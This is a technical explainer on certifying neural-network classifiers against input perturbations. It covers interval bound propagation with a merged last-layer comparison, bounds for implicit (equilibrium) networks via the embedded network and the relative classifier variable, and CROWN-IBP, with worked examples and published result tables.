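In the appendix, Gowal and colleagues measure the effect of merging on MNIST at ε = 0.4, a large radius they chose to stress the method. They trained three networks ten times in each configuration. They also varied the loss between cross-entropy and an older loss that applies softplus, ln(1 + e^v), to the bound for each rival separately. The table gives the median verified error over the ten runs. Verified error is 100% minus certified accuracy, so lower is better.

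| Network | Loss | Trained on separate scores | Trained on merged bound | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Softplus | 30.09% | 26.21% | 3.88 |
| Small | Cross-entropy | 25.67% | 24.94% | 0.73 |
| Medium | Softplus | 20.24% | 19.96% | 0.28 |
| Medium | Cross-entropy | 18.10% | 18.02% | 0.08 |
| Large | Softplus | 18.32% | 18.03% | 0.29 |
| Large | Cross-entropy | 16.39% | 16.33% | 0.06 |

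The main text calls the gain "small but consistent", and larger for models of limited capacity. Merging does lower all six medians. But with cross-entropy, the loss that Gowal and colleagues recommend, the gains are smaller than the variation between runs. For the small network, the middle half of the runs spans 24.04% to 26.71% without merging and 23.10% to 26.63% with it. For the large network, the gain is 0.06 points, or six images out of 10,000. Gowal and colleagues add that merging tends to make results more consistent between runs. The range of the middle half does narrow for the medium and large networks, but it widens for the small one.

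Every row uses the merged bound for the final evaluation, so the table compares two ways of training. It doesn't measure how many certificates a given network would lose if we evaluated it with the separate-score test, and that number could be much larger than the difference between the two training methods.

The loss formula may explain why merging adds so little. The loss from bounding the scores separately depends on the radii r_i and on how much the two classes' weights overlap. Training on boxes of either kind shrinks the radii, and the loss shrinks in proportion.

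Training on separate scores also reduces the overlap between the classes' weights. If w_ti and w_ji are both positive, lowering each by a small amount δ leaves D_j unchanged but raises S_j by 2δr_i. Gradient descent on the separate-score loss therefore creates a pressure, absent in ordinary training, to remove weight that the two classes share.

With many classes, a network with too few hidden units may be unable to remove the overlap without changing its decisions. Two hidden units are enough to distinguish four classes if the weight rows are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), but the first two classes then share a weight on the first unit. When comparing these two classes, the separate-score test deducts 2r_1 + 2r_2 for the perturbation, while the difference test deducts only 2r_2. With four hidden units, each class can have its own unit, with weight 1 for that class and 0 for the others.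 No two classes then share a nonzero weight, so the two tests agree.

A network with more units in its last hidden layer has more room for the arrangement with little overlap. In the experiment, that layer has 100 units in the small network and 512 in both the medium and large ones. This could explain why the gains are much bigger for the small network and nearly equal for the other two, even though the large network has about five times as many hidden units in total as the medium one. Three networks are too few to establish the explanation, but it fits the remark by Gowal and colleagues that models with larger capacity can adapt to get tight bounds.

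### Box bounds against an exact solver

Gowal and colleagues also checked how much box bounds understate the robustness of their trained networks overall. They ran an exact solver on the same networks, using mixed-integer programming, which represents whether each uncertain ReLU is on or off with a variable that must be 0 or 1.

| Dataset and radius | Verified error, boxes | Verified error, solver | Gap in points |
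|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% | 0.69 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% | 0.05 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% | 0.16 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% | 5.90 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% | 0.48 |
| SVHN, ε = 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% | 1.75 |

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, boxes miss a net 16 images out of 10,000. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, they miss 590, about 12% of the images the solver certifies. The wider gap may come from the small radius. When ε is small, even fairly loose boxes add little to the training loss, so training does less to tighten them.

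The solver's error figures may be slightly too high. Gowal and colleagues gave the solver ten minutes per image. If it didn't finish, they used a linear relaxation, and if that failed too, they counted the image as vulnerable. PGD attacks on the CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 produced an error of 45.09%, so its true robust error lies between 45.09% and 49.98%.

The cause of the gaps depends on which test produced the box column. If it was the difference test, the gaps come entirely from hidden-layer looseness, and the separate-score test might have missed many more images. If it was the separate-score test, the gaps also include the loss from bounding each score separately, and merging the last layer could recover only part of the 0.16-point gap on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Either way, the difference test comes at least as close to the solver as the table shows.

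These networks were trained to have tight boxes, and the results don't carry over to networks trained in other ways. They were also among the best of their time. Their verified error on MNIST at ε = 0.3 was 8.05%, compared with 19.32% for the best earlier method. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, though, Wong and colleagues' method, which uses tighter bounds, did better, with a verified error of 46.11%. Later IBP training has improved on the CIFAR-10 figure, and the network in *CTBENCH* has a verified error of 44.01%.

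### Time and memory

Gowal and colleagues timed one epoch of training for the small MNIST network on a single graphics processor.

| Training method | Time per epoch |
|---|---|
| Standard | 1.5 seconds |
| IBP | 3.5 seconds |
| Adversarial training with seven PGD steps | 8.5 seconds |
| Wong and colleagues | 2 minutes |

Training for 100 epochs took about six minutes with IBP and more than three hours with the method of Wong and colleagues. The hardware is long out of date, but IBP's relative speed is why boxes became the standard choice for training.

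Merging the comparison with the last layer adds little arithmetic. We can get the centre of each score difference by computing the scores at the hidden centre m and subtracting. The radius takes more work because it requires |w_t − w_j| for each rival, which we can't recover from |w_t| and |w_j|, so we have to subtract the weight rows before taking absolute values. With K classes and n hidden units, this takes (K − 1)n subtractions and as many multiplications for each example, which is the same order as evaluating the last layer. In the large CIFAR-10 network, that layer has 5,120 of about 17 million weights.

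Memory can be a bigger problem. An ordinary layer applies one weight matrix to every example in a batch, but the merged matrix depends on the example's label. A straightforward program builds a separate matrix for each example, with (K − 1)n entries. For 100 images of digits, ten classes and 512 hidden units, these matrices take less than 2 megabytes. For 1,024 images, 1,000 classes and the same number of hidden units, they take about 2.1 gigabytes, while the original weight matrix takes 2 megabytes.

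Examples with the same label can share a matrix, which solves the problem when there are ten classes. But with 1,000 equally common classes, a random batch of 1,024 images contains about 640 different labels, so sharing saves only about a third. The program can also handle the rivals a few at a time, which saves memory but takes longer. Loss fusion instead bounds the training loss directly, without forming the score differences.

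Spreading the batch over several processors also reduces the memory each one needs. Gowal and colleagues trained a 1,000-class ImageNet network with batches of 1,024 on 32 processors, so each would need about 65 megabytes for the merged matrices if the last hidden layer had 512 units. A certificate for this network requires the correct class to score higher than the other 999. The network classified 15.96% of the validation images correctly, and box bounds certified 6.13% of all validation images at ε = 1/255. A network with the usual training classified 51.16% correctly, but Gowal and colleagues could certify none of its predictions.

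The memory cost mostly disappears after training. The weights no longer change, so a developer can sort the test images by label and build one merged matrix at a time. For a single new input, the developer needs only the matrix for the class the network predicts.

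## The relative classifier variable in implicit networks

If a network's scores are linear functions of a hidden vector and we have a box around that vector, we can merge the comparison with the last layer, however the network computes the vector. In *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks*, Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues (2021) used the same subtraction for implicit networks, which solve an equation instead of passing the input through a stack of layers. They called the vector of score differences the relative classifier variable. They also tightened the hidden box itself for networks whose units feed back into themselves, and their experiments partly separate the two gains.

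### Networks defined by an equation

An implicit network has a hidden vector h that appears on both sides of its defining equation:

h = Φ(A h + B x + b)

y = C h + c.

Here x is the input, A, B and C are weight matrices, b and c are bias vectors, and Φ applies an activation function to each coordinate. (Jafarpour and colleagues write u for the input and x for the hidden vector.) The rows of C are the class weight rows w_k. The activation function must be increasing with a slope of at most 1, as ReLU is.

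For example, take one input and one hidden unit with h = ReLU(−0.5h + x). At x = 1.5 the solution is h = 1, because −0.5 + 1.5 = 1. A computer can find it by starting from 0 and repeatedly applying the right-hand side, which gives 1.5, 0.75, 1.125, 0.94 and so on. Each repetition acts like another layer with the same weights, so an implicit network behaves like an infinitely deep network. Researchers also call these networks deep equilibrium models. They need less memory to train than deep networks of similar accuracy, because a developer can compute the gradients from the solution alone, without storing the intermediate steps.

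An ordinary feedforward network is a special case. If we stack all its hidden layers into one vector h, the matrix A contains the weights from each layer to the next and zeros everywhere else.

### Putting a box around the solution

Suppose each input coordinate lies between the matching entries of x_low and x_high. We want limits h_low and h_high that contain the solution for every such input. For any matrix M, let [M]⁺ be M with its negative entries replaced by zero, and [M]⁻ be M with its positive entries replaced by zero. The lowest value of M h over the box from h_low to h_high is [M]⁺ h_low + [M]⁻ h_high, since the minimum pairs positive weights with lower limits and negative weights with upper limits. The formulas for centres and radii give the same limits, written here in terms of the endpoints.

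If we apply this rule to the implicit equation, we get plain IBP for implicit networks:

h_low = Φ([A]⁺ h_low + [A]⁻ h_high + [B]⁺ x_low + [B]⁻ x_high + b)

h_high = Φ([A]⁺ h_high + [A]⁻ h_low + [B]⁺ x_high + [B]⁻ x_low + b).

The limits are themselves the solution of an equation. Wei and Kolter (2022) built a type of layer on this idea in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation* and showed that the solution exists and is unique if the weights have a certain form.

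In the one-unit example, if x ranges from 1 to 2, the true solution h = x/1.5 ranges from 0.67 to 1.33. Plain IBP solves h_low = ReLU(1 − 0.5h_high) and h_high = ReLU(2 − 0.5h_low), which gives h_low = 0 and h_high = 2, a range three times as wide.

The excess comes from the unit's negative weight on itself. To find the lower limit, plain IBP multiplies this weight by the upper limit, as if the unit could be at its lowest value on the left of the equation and its highest on the right. The separate-score test has the same kind of error when it combines a low y_t and a high y_j that never occur together.

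Jafarpour and colleagues avoid this by leaving the diagonal of A out of the sorting by sign. They split A into two parts. The first, P, contains the whole diagonal and the positive entries off the diagonal. The second, N, contains the negative entries off the diagonal. A square matrix with no negative entries off its diagonal is called a Metzler matrix, so P is the Metzler part of A. The new equations are

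h_low = Φ(P h_low + N h_high + [B]⁺ x_low + [B]⁻ x_high + b)

h_high = Φ(P h_high + N h_low + [B]⁺ x_high + [B]⁻ x_low + b).

Together they form what Jafarpour and colleagues call the embedded network, an implicit network with twice as many inputs, hidden units and outputs. It takes a box as input and returns a box. Solving it takes about as much computation as two forward passes through the original. In the example, both limits are exact. The lower limit now satisfies h_low = ReLU(1 − 0.5h_low), which gives 0.67, and the upper limit is 1.33.

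It may seem unsafe to pair a negative weight with the lower limit when computing a lower limit. To see why it is sound, consider an iteration that moves only part of the way at each step:

new h_i = (1 − α) h_i + α φ(A_ii h_i + terms from the other units and the input),

where φ is the activation function and α is between 0 and 1. This iteration has the same solutions as the original equation. If A_ii = −0.5, raising h_i by 1 adds 1 − α through the first term and takes away at most 0.5α through the second. For any α up to 2/3, the total effect is not negative, so a higher h_i never leads to a lower new h_i. The lower limit of h_i is therefore the right value to use for the new lower limit. If the box contains h before a step, it also contains h after the step, and this remains true as the iteration settles.

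This treatment applies only to a unit's weight on itself. For example, two units might inhibit each other, with h_1 = ReLU(−0.5h_2 + x) and h_2 = ReLU(−0.5h_1 + x), where x is again between 1 and 2. Both units still equal x/1.5. But because the negative weights are now off the diagonal, the embedded network gives bounds of 0 to 2 for each unit, no better than plain IBP.

The gain also disappears for feedforward networks, because no unit feeds back into itself and the diagonal of A is therefore zero. In *Comparative Analysis of Interval Reachability for Robust Implicit and Feedforward Neural Networks*, Davydov, Jafarpour and colleagues (2022) prove that the embedded network gives exactly the IBP limits in this case. For implicit networks, they prove that the embedded network's box is never wider than that of plain IBP if the largest eigenvalue of |A| is below 1. This condition ensures that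 plain IBP has a unique solution to compare with.

### What the condition on A guarantees

An equation with h on both sides may have no solution, or several. To rule this out, Jafarpour and colleagues require that

A_ii + Σ (η_j/η_i) |A_ij| < 1 for every unit i,

where the sum runs over the other units j, and the η are positive numbers that a developer can choose to rescale the units. The largest value of the left-hand side over all units is the matrix measure of A. If every η is 1, the condition limits each unit's weight on itself plus the total size of its weights on the other units.

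The condition guarantees that the implicit network has exactly one solution for every input. It guarantees the same for the embedded network, with h_low no higher than h_high and the true solution between them. The partial-step iteration converges to both solutions from any starting point, as long as α is at most 1/(1 + s), where s is the size of the most negative weight that any unit has on itself. If the matrix measure is μ, then at the largest allowed α each step multiplies the error by at most

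1 − (1 − max(μ, 0))/(1 + s).

A more familiar requirement is that the absolute values in each row of A add up to less than 1. A condition on the matrix measure is less restrictive because a negative diagonal entry lowers the measure. For the single unit h = ReLU(−2h + x), the absolute value is 2 but the matrix measure is −2. Starting from h = 0 with x = 1, the simple iteration alternates between 0 and 1, while the partial-step iteration with α = 1/3 reaches the solution, h = 1/3, in one step.

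Plain IBP has no such guarantee. For the same unit, with x between 1 and 2, its simple iteration alternates between the limits (0, 0) and (1, 2). Its equations also have two solutions, the box from 0 to 2 and a pair with lower limit 1 and upper limit 0, which isn't a box. Even with no perturbation, at x = 1, the box from 0 to 1 satisfies the equations. The embedded network gives the true range in both cases, 1/3 to 2/3 when x is between 1 and 2, and the single point 1/3 when x is 1.

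Wei and Kolter avoid these failures by restricting the weights. Davydov and colleagues object that the restrictions limit what the network can represent. The matrix measure condition is also a restriction, but every feedforward network satisfies it, however large its weights, because one can choose values of η that grow quickly enough from layer to layer.

The condition does not guarantee tight boxes. The two units that inhibit each other have a matrix measure of 0.5, and their box is still three times too wide.

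### The relative classifier variable

Once we have the hidden box, the classification problem is the same as for a feedforward network. With K classes, the relative classifier variable z is a vector of K − 1 entries, y_t − y_j for each rival class j.

In matrix form, z = T y. Each row of T belongs to one rival, with 1 in the column of the correct class, −1 in the column of the rival and 0 elsewhere. T is the comparison matrix from last-layer merging with its signs reversed, and like that matrix it depends on the label. Since y = C h + c, we have

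z = T C h + T c.

The row of T C for rival j is w_t − w_j. Applying the rule for lower limits to this matrix gives

z_low = [T C]⁺ h_low + [T C]⁻ h_high + T c,

and the entry of z_low for rival j is the D_j of the difference test.

The first part of the paper's Lemma 3 is that the network assigns class t to every allowed input if every entry of z_low is positive. The solution h for any allowed input lies between h_low and h_high. A positive entry of T C times the matching entry of h_low is therefore at most that same entry times the matching entry of h. For a negative entry, the same is true with h_high. Adding up these inequalities gives z ≥ z_low > 0, so y_t exceeds every other score.

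The second part is that whenever the separate-score test certifies an input, the entries of z_low are also positive. Let y_low and y_high be the separate limits on the scores. The separate-score test checks whether every entry of

[T]⁺ y_low + [T]⁻ y_high

is positive, because [T]⁺ picks out the correct class and [T]⁻ subtracts the rival. Now substitute the limits on the scores, y_low = [C]⁺ h_low + [C]⁻ h_high + c and y_high = [C]⁺ h_high + [C]⁻ h_low + c. The expression becomes

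F h_low + G h_high + T c,

with F = [T]⁺[C]⁺ + [T]⁻[C]⁻ and G = [T]⁺[C]⁻ + [T]⁻[C]⁺. A product of two non-negative or two non-positive matrices has no negative entries, so F has none. By the same reasoning G has no positive entries. Their sum is T C.

So F and G split T C into a non-negative part and a non-positive part, but not always in the most economical way. For example, an entry of 0.5 in T C may come from 2 in F and −1.5 in G, whereas [T C]⁺ and [T C]⁻ split it into 0.5 and 0. In general,

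F = [T C]⁺ + E and G = [T C]⁻ − E,

where E has no negative entries. Subtracting the two lower bounds gives

z_low − (F h_low + G h_high + T c) = E (h_high − h_low) ≥ 0.

Therefore z_low is at least as large as the bound from separate scores, and if that bound is positive, so is z_low.

Jafarpour and colleagues give only the inequality. For rival j, the left-hand side is D_j − S_j, so the formula for the loss from separate scores gives the size of the gain. Neither proof uses the implicit equation, so the lemma holds for any hidden box, however one computes it.

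The converse of the second part fails when every D_j is positive but some rival's D_j is no larger than this gain. An example is the one-unit network with h = ReLU(−0.5h + x), x from 1 to 2, and scores y_t = 3h and y_j = 2h + 0.5. The correct class always wins because its lead is h − 0.5 and h is at least 2/3. The table gives the lower bound on this lead for each combination of hidden box and test.

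| Hidden box | Separate-score test | Difference test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain IBP, 0 to 2 | −4.50 | −0.50 |
| Embedded network, 0.67 to 1.33 | −1.17 | 0.17 |

Only the embedded network with the difference test certifies the input, and its bound is exact. The gain from subtracting first is proportional to the radius, so tightening the box also reduces this gain, from 4 to 1.33.

The two tests agree in the small example that Jafarpour and colleagues use to illustrate their boxes. It has two hidden units, and C is the identity matrix, so each score is one of the units and the classes share no weight. The example therefore shows only the effect of treating the diagonal separately. Plain IBP bounds the first score between 0.0342 and 1.7265 and the second between 0 and 2.1026. The embedded network bounds them between 0.3939 and 1.6061 and between 0.6364 and 2.0303, which gives a box with less than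 half the area.

### The test on handwritten digits

Jafarpour and colleagues then compared four certification methods on one MNIST network with 100 hidden units. The network was a NEMON, a type introduced in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions* (Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues, 2021). To build A, a developer starts from an arbitrary matrix and subtracts from each diagonal entry the sum of the absolute values in its row. With every η equal to 1, this guarantees a matrix measure of at most 0, so training can adjust the weights freely without breaking the condition. The network was trained for 15 epochs with no term in the loss to encourage robustness.

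The table shows the average time, over ten trials, to check all 10,000 test images at one perturbation radius.

| Method | Hidden box | Test on the scores | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | None | Separate | 2.250 s |
| IBP | Plain | Separate | 218.099 s |
| Embedded network | Diagonal kept apart | Separate | 9.087 s |
| Embedded network with relative variable | Diagonal kept apart | Difference | 11.291 s |

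The first method uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast any score can change with the input. It certified fewer images than the two methods with embedded networks. IBP certified no images at any radius tested.

The construction of A probably explains why IBP did so badly. A matrix measure of at most 0 forces each unit's weight on itself to be negative and at least as large in magnitude as its rescaled weights on all the other units combined. Plain IBP pairs each of these negative weights with the wrong limit. Its equations may also have had several solutions or an iteration that didn't settle, as in the example with a weight of −2, which would also explain the long running time. Wei and Kolter designed their layers so that plain IBP would work on them. This network wasn't designed that way, so the result doesn't mean that boxes are useless for implicit networks in general.

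Only the last two rows isolate the effect of the relative classifier variable, because they share the same network and the same hidden boxes. The extra computation added 2.2 seconds, or 24%, to the time for 10,000 images. Jafarpour and colleagues plot the share of certified images against the radius and report that the relative variable gives additional tightness, but they don't quantify it. If the output weights were random, as they are before training, and the hidden box grew in proportion to the radius, the difference test would certify a typical image up to a radius about 41% larger. Training changes the weights, so this is only a rough guide.

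The comparison omits a fifth method, plain IBP with the difference test. In the one-unit example, that combination fails narrowly, while the separate-score test fails by a wide margin. It might also have certified nothing on the MNIST network, but the experiment does not show whether it would.

Jafarpour and colleagues also attacked the network with PGD and a simpler one-step method. Many more images survived these attacks than were certified, especially at larger radii. Some of this gap must come from loose bounds on the hidden layer, which the relative variable cannot tighten, and some may come from successful attacks that the two methods missed. The experiment doesn't show how much comes from each.

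The paper's definition of robustness contains a slip. Under Equation 11, a network is robust if the correct class's largest lead over its best rival in the input box is positive. The definition should use the smallest lead, since the largest is positive as soon as one allowed input keeps its class. *Robust Training and Verification of Implicit Neural Networks* (Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues, 2022), a workshop review of this line of work, repeats the slip. The slip doesn't affect the results, because all four methods compute lower bounds on the smallest lead.

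Tighter bounds for implicit networks were already available, but they took far longer to compute. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) uses semidefinite programming, a form of optimization over matrices. Its most precise method needed 1,350 seconds per image, while the embedded network with the relative variable needs about a thousandth of a second. At ε = 0.1 in each pixel, the semidefinite method certified none of 100 test images, but this is little evidence against the method, because PGD found adversarial examples for 85% of them. Useful certificates at such a radius require training the network for certification.

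### Training on the bounded differences

Davydov and colleagues train implicit networks on the same worst-case cross-entropy loss as feedforward networks trained with the merged bound, taking each D_j from z_low. They also mix it with the ordinary loss, but their κ is the weight of the worst-case term, while in Gowal and colleagues κ is the weight of the ordinary loss. Both κ and ε are 0 for the first ten epochs. Over the next ten, κ rises to 0.75 and ε to 0.1, and both stay there until epoch 40. The weights keep the NEMON form, so the embedded network has a unique solution at every training step.

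The experiment compared implicit networks of 100 units with feedforward networks that have five hidden layers of 100, 75, 50, 40 and 25 units. The implicit networks had 89,710 trainable parameters and the feedforward ones 93,200. Davydov and colleagues trained five networks of each kind for robustness, using IBP for the feedforward ones, and five of each kind without robustness training. The table shows average accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.1 where they or the workshop review report it.

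| Network | Training | Certified | Under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | Ordinary | 0% | 8.04% |
| Implicit | On z_low | 83.13% | 85.84% |
| Feedforward | IBP | 79.26% | Not given |

Training on z_low nearly closes the gap between certificates and attacks. For the implicit networks, average true robust accuracy lies between 83.13% and 85.84%. This training lowered their clean accuracy by "a few percentage points", and the feedforward networks had a similar drop.

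The implicit networks certified 3.87 points more than the feedforward ones, but this gap doesn't isolate the effect of the relative classifier variable, because the networks also differ in depth and in the width of their last hidden layer, which has 100 units in one kind and 25 in the other. A box passes through five hidden layers in the feedforward networks and may widen at each. It is also unclear whether Davydov and colleagues subtracted the feedforward networks' scores before bounding them. They define the IBP output as a box around the scores, and if they compared those limits directly, part of the gap could come from the weaker test. With only 25 units for ten classes, it would be hard to keep the classes' weights from overlapping.

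The baseline is also weak. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues had already used box bounds to certify 97.08% of MNIST test images at ε = 0.1, with convolutional networks and longer training. Davydov and colleagues conclude that robustly trained implicit networks are more robust than comparable feedforward ones, but their experiment supports this only for small, fully connected networks on one dataset and at one training radius.

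According to the workshop review by Jafarpour and colleagues, an epoch took 23.9 seconds on average when training on z_low, and 9.8 seconds when training with a penalty on the network's Lipschitz constant instead. The ratio of 2.4 is close to the 2.3 that Gowal and colleagues measured between IBP and ordinary training, as expected if the embedded network takes about as much computation as two forward passes. The ratio is only approximate, though. The original NEMON paper by Jafarpour and colleagues also gives 9.8 seconds per epoch, but for batches of 300 images, while the review describes batches of 100, so the figure may have come from the earlier experiment. In the review, Jafarpour and colleagues conclude that training with the Lipschitz penalty is much faster and that training on z_low gives more accurate and more robust networks.

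In *CerDEQ*, Li, Wang and Lin (2022) extended training with bounds for implicit networks to harder datasets. They report a certified accuracy of 35.28% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, compared with the 31.56% that the feedforward networks of Gowal and colleagues had reached with box bounds. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset of small photographs, the certified accuracy was 5.55%. Li, Wang and Lin described both results as the best at the time among models built from regular convolution and linear layers.

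### How new the variable was

The algebra behind the relative classifier variable was already part of IBP, the method Gowal and colleagues published in 2018. Each entry of z_low is their merged bound with its sign reversed, and their inequality implies the second part of Lemma 3. The abstract of the 2021 paper nevertheless presents "a novel relative classifier variable" as a contribution "of independent value". Jafarpour and colleagues cite the 2018 paper as the source of IBP, but in their comparison they pair IBP with the separate-score test, which makes the relative variable look like an advance over IBP.

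In the sequel, Davydov and colleagues credit the variable more carefully, introducing it as "following" their own earlier work and equation 3 of a 2020 paper by Zhang, Chen and colleagues on training verifiably robust networks. The workshop review gives the same credit. Neither paper lists the variable among its new results.

The 2021 paper applied the subtraction to implicit networks, named it and stated as a lemma that it never loses a certificate. Its more original contribution is the embedded network, which is useful with any test of the scores. Methods of this kind have since become standard. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), which studies how boxes behave as a network's input sequence grows, lists interval solutions of such equations among the classical tools it uses "without claim".

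Jafarpour and colleagues suggest state transformations as future work, meaning that one would change the coordinates of the hidden vector before drawing a box around it. The relative classifier variable makes this kind of change to the scores. The two units that inhibit each other show what it could do inside the network. With x between 1 and 2, the box from 0 to 2 is loose, but it is tight enough to show that the input to each ReLU never falls below 0. Both equations are therefore linear over the whole range, and adding and subtracting them gives

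h_1 + h_2 = −0.5(h_1 + h_2) + 2x

h_1 − h_2 = 0.5(h_1 − h_2).

In these coordinates the negative weight is on the diagonal, where the embedded network handles it exactly. The sum is between 1.33 and 2.67 and the difference is 0, so each unit is between 0.67 and 1.33, which is its true range.

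## Bounding the score difference through every layer

Merging the comparison with the last layer accounts for how two scores vary together, but only as functions of the last hidden vector. The box around that vector still allows its coordinates to vary independently, even when they depend on the same pixels. Linear relaxation avoids this by carrying the comparison back to the input. It starts from the row w_t − w_j, replaces each ReLU with straight lines that bound it, and ends with a linear function of the input that never exceeds the true score difference.

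### One hidden layer, worked through

Suppose the input v of a ReLU unit can range from −p to q, where p and q are positive. Two straight lines enclose the ReLU on this range:

αv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ q(v + p)/(p + q).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. If v cannot change sign, the ReLU is already linear and needs no approximation.

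The small network from *Certified Training* shows what this gains. Both inputs range from −1 to 1, class 1 is correct, and

v_1 = 0.5x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.4, which ranges from −0.4 to 1.2

v_2 = 0.2x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.4, which ranges from −0.3 to 1.1

y_1 − y_2 = h_1 − h_2 + 0.8, with h_1 = ReLU(v_1) and h_2 = ReLU(v_2).

With a box around h, the difference test gives −0.3, although the true minimum is 0.3.

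For the backward bound, h_1 has a positive weight in the difference, so we replace it with its lower line. With α = 1 this is v_1. The weight on h_2 is negative, so we use its upper line, 1.1(v_2 + 0.3)/1.4, or about 0.786v_2 + 0.236. Substituting both gives

y_1 − y_2 ≥ v_1 − 0.786v_2 + 0.564 = 0.343x_1 − 0.093x_2 + 0.65.

The lowest value over the input box is 0.65 − 0.343 − 0.093 = 0.214, which certifies the input. Raising x_2 raises both hidden units, and these two effects nearly cancel in the final row.

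Subtracting the scores first still affects the lower bound on the correct class's lead. The table gives this bound for each way of handling the hidden layer.

| Hidden layer | Scores bounded separately | Difference bounded |
|---|---|---|
| Box | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Lines, α = 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Lines, α = 1 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Exact | 0.26 | 0.30 |

With α = 1, bounding the scores separately loosens the bound on their difference by 0.18. The loss formula for separate scores gives the same figure when applied to the input weights. Both y_1 and y_2 increase with x_2, at rates of 0.092 and 0.185, and twice the smaller rate is 0.18.

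The slope α matters just as much. In this example any α above 0.25 yields a certificate, and α = 0 does no better than the box. CROWN, the 2018 method that most later work builds on, sets α to 1 if q is larger than p and to 0 otherwise, which keeps the two lines close together. But with α = 1 the lower line can fall below the box's lower bound. At v = −0.4 the line gives −0.4, while the box gives 0 because a ReLU is never negative. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) points out that α = 0 is the choice that guarantees a relaxation at least as tight as a box.

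### CROWN-IBP

In a deeper network, we repeat the same step. We multiply the row by the weight matrix of the layer below, replace that layer's ReLUs with lines, and continue until the row has one weight for each input coordinate. But to choose each pair of lines, we need the limits −p and q for its unit. CROWN computes them by running a separate backward pass from each hidden unit, treating that unit as the output.

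*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduces CROWN-IBP, which avoids most of this work. It takes the limits for the hidden units from ordinary box propagation and runs a single backward pass, for the score differences only. For a network with L layers of n units and K classes, this backward pass takes about K times as long as an ordinary prediction, while CROWN takes about Ln times as long. With six layers of 1,000 units and ten classes, the factors are 10 and 6,000.

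The measured gaps in running time are smaller because GPUs do much of the work in parallel. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) reports 0.006 seconds per image for IBP, 0.011 for CROWN-IBP and 0.25 for CROWN.

More computation doesn't guarantee a better bound. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks with IBP and then certified them with both IBP and CROWN.

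| Dataset and radius | Verified error, IBP | Verified error, CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% |

*Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* traces the cases where CROWN is looser than IBP to CROWN's rule for choosing α, and proves that lines chosen to stay within the box would make CROWN at least as tight as IBP. Since both bounds are valid, a developer can also compute both and keep the higher one. On networks that were not trained for box bounds, CROWN is usually tighter than IBP. According to *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), CROWN-IBP is in practice tighter than IBP and looser than CROWN, although no theorem guarantees either.

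### What CROWN-IBP gains over plain boxes

CROWN-IBP is the name of both the bound and a training method that uses it. In training, Zhang and colleagues compute the worst-case cross-entropy from a weighted average of two lower bounds on each score difference, one from the backward pass and one from IBP with the last layer merged. The weight on the backward bound falls from 1 to 0 while ε rises to its training value, so training ends with boxes alone, and they also evaluate the finished network with boxes. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, they instead use the backward bound throughout training and in the final evaluation.

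They compared the two methods on Gowal and colleagues' largest architecture, with three schedules for mixing in the ordinary loss. For each method, the table shows the network with the lowest verified error.

| Dataset and radius | Verified error, IBP | Verified error, CROWN-IBP | Clean error, IBP | Clean error, CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 2.75% | 2.24% | 1.08% | 1.17% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 4.75% | 4.13% | 2.12% | 1.82% |
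| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 8.47% | 7.02% | 2.12% | 1.82% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.4 | 14.80% | 12.06% | 2.74% | 2.17% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 55.19% | 46.03% | 39.22% | 28.48% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 70.81% | 66.94% | 58.43% | 54.02% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | 78.12% | 76.80% | 68.97% | 66.06% |

The IBP error at 8/255 is higher than the 68.44% that Gowal and colleagues published. They told Zhang and colleagues that they needed an additional loss from adversarial training to get that result, and that the error was 73.52% without it.

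The gain at 2/255 is by far the largest, at 9.16 points, but both the training and the final test differ in this row. PGD attacks help separate their effects. The attacks cause errors on just over 50% of the test images for the IBP-trained network, so its true robust error is at least that high, while that of the network trained with CROWN-IBP is at most 46.03%. So at least four points of the gain come from a more robust network, and a tighter test of the IBP-trained network could not have recovered them. At 8/255, the IBP-trained network's error under attack, 68.73%, is also above the CROWN-IBP network's verified error.

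In the remaining rows, boxes provide the final certificates for both networks, so the backward bound helps only by guiding training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the early steps, when boxes are too loose to give a useful signal. By the end of the ramp-up, the two bounds were almost equal on the networks they tracked. (Training on a tighter relaxation all the way through often gives worse networks than training on boxes, for reasons that belong with the discussion of training.)

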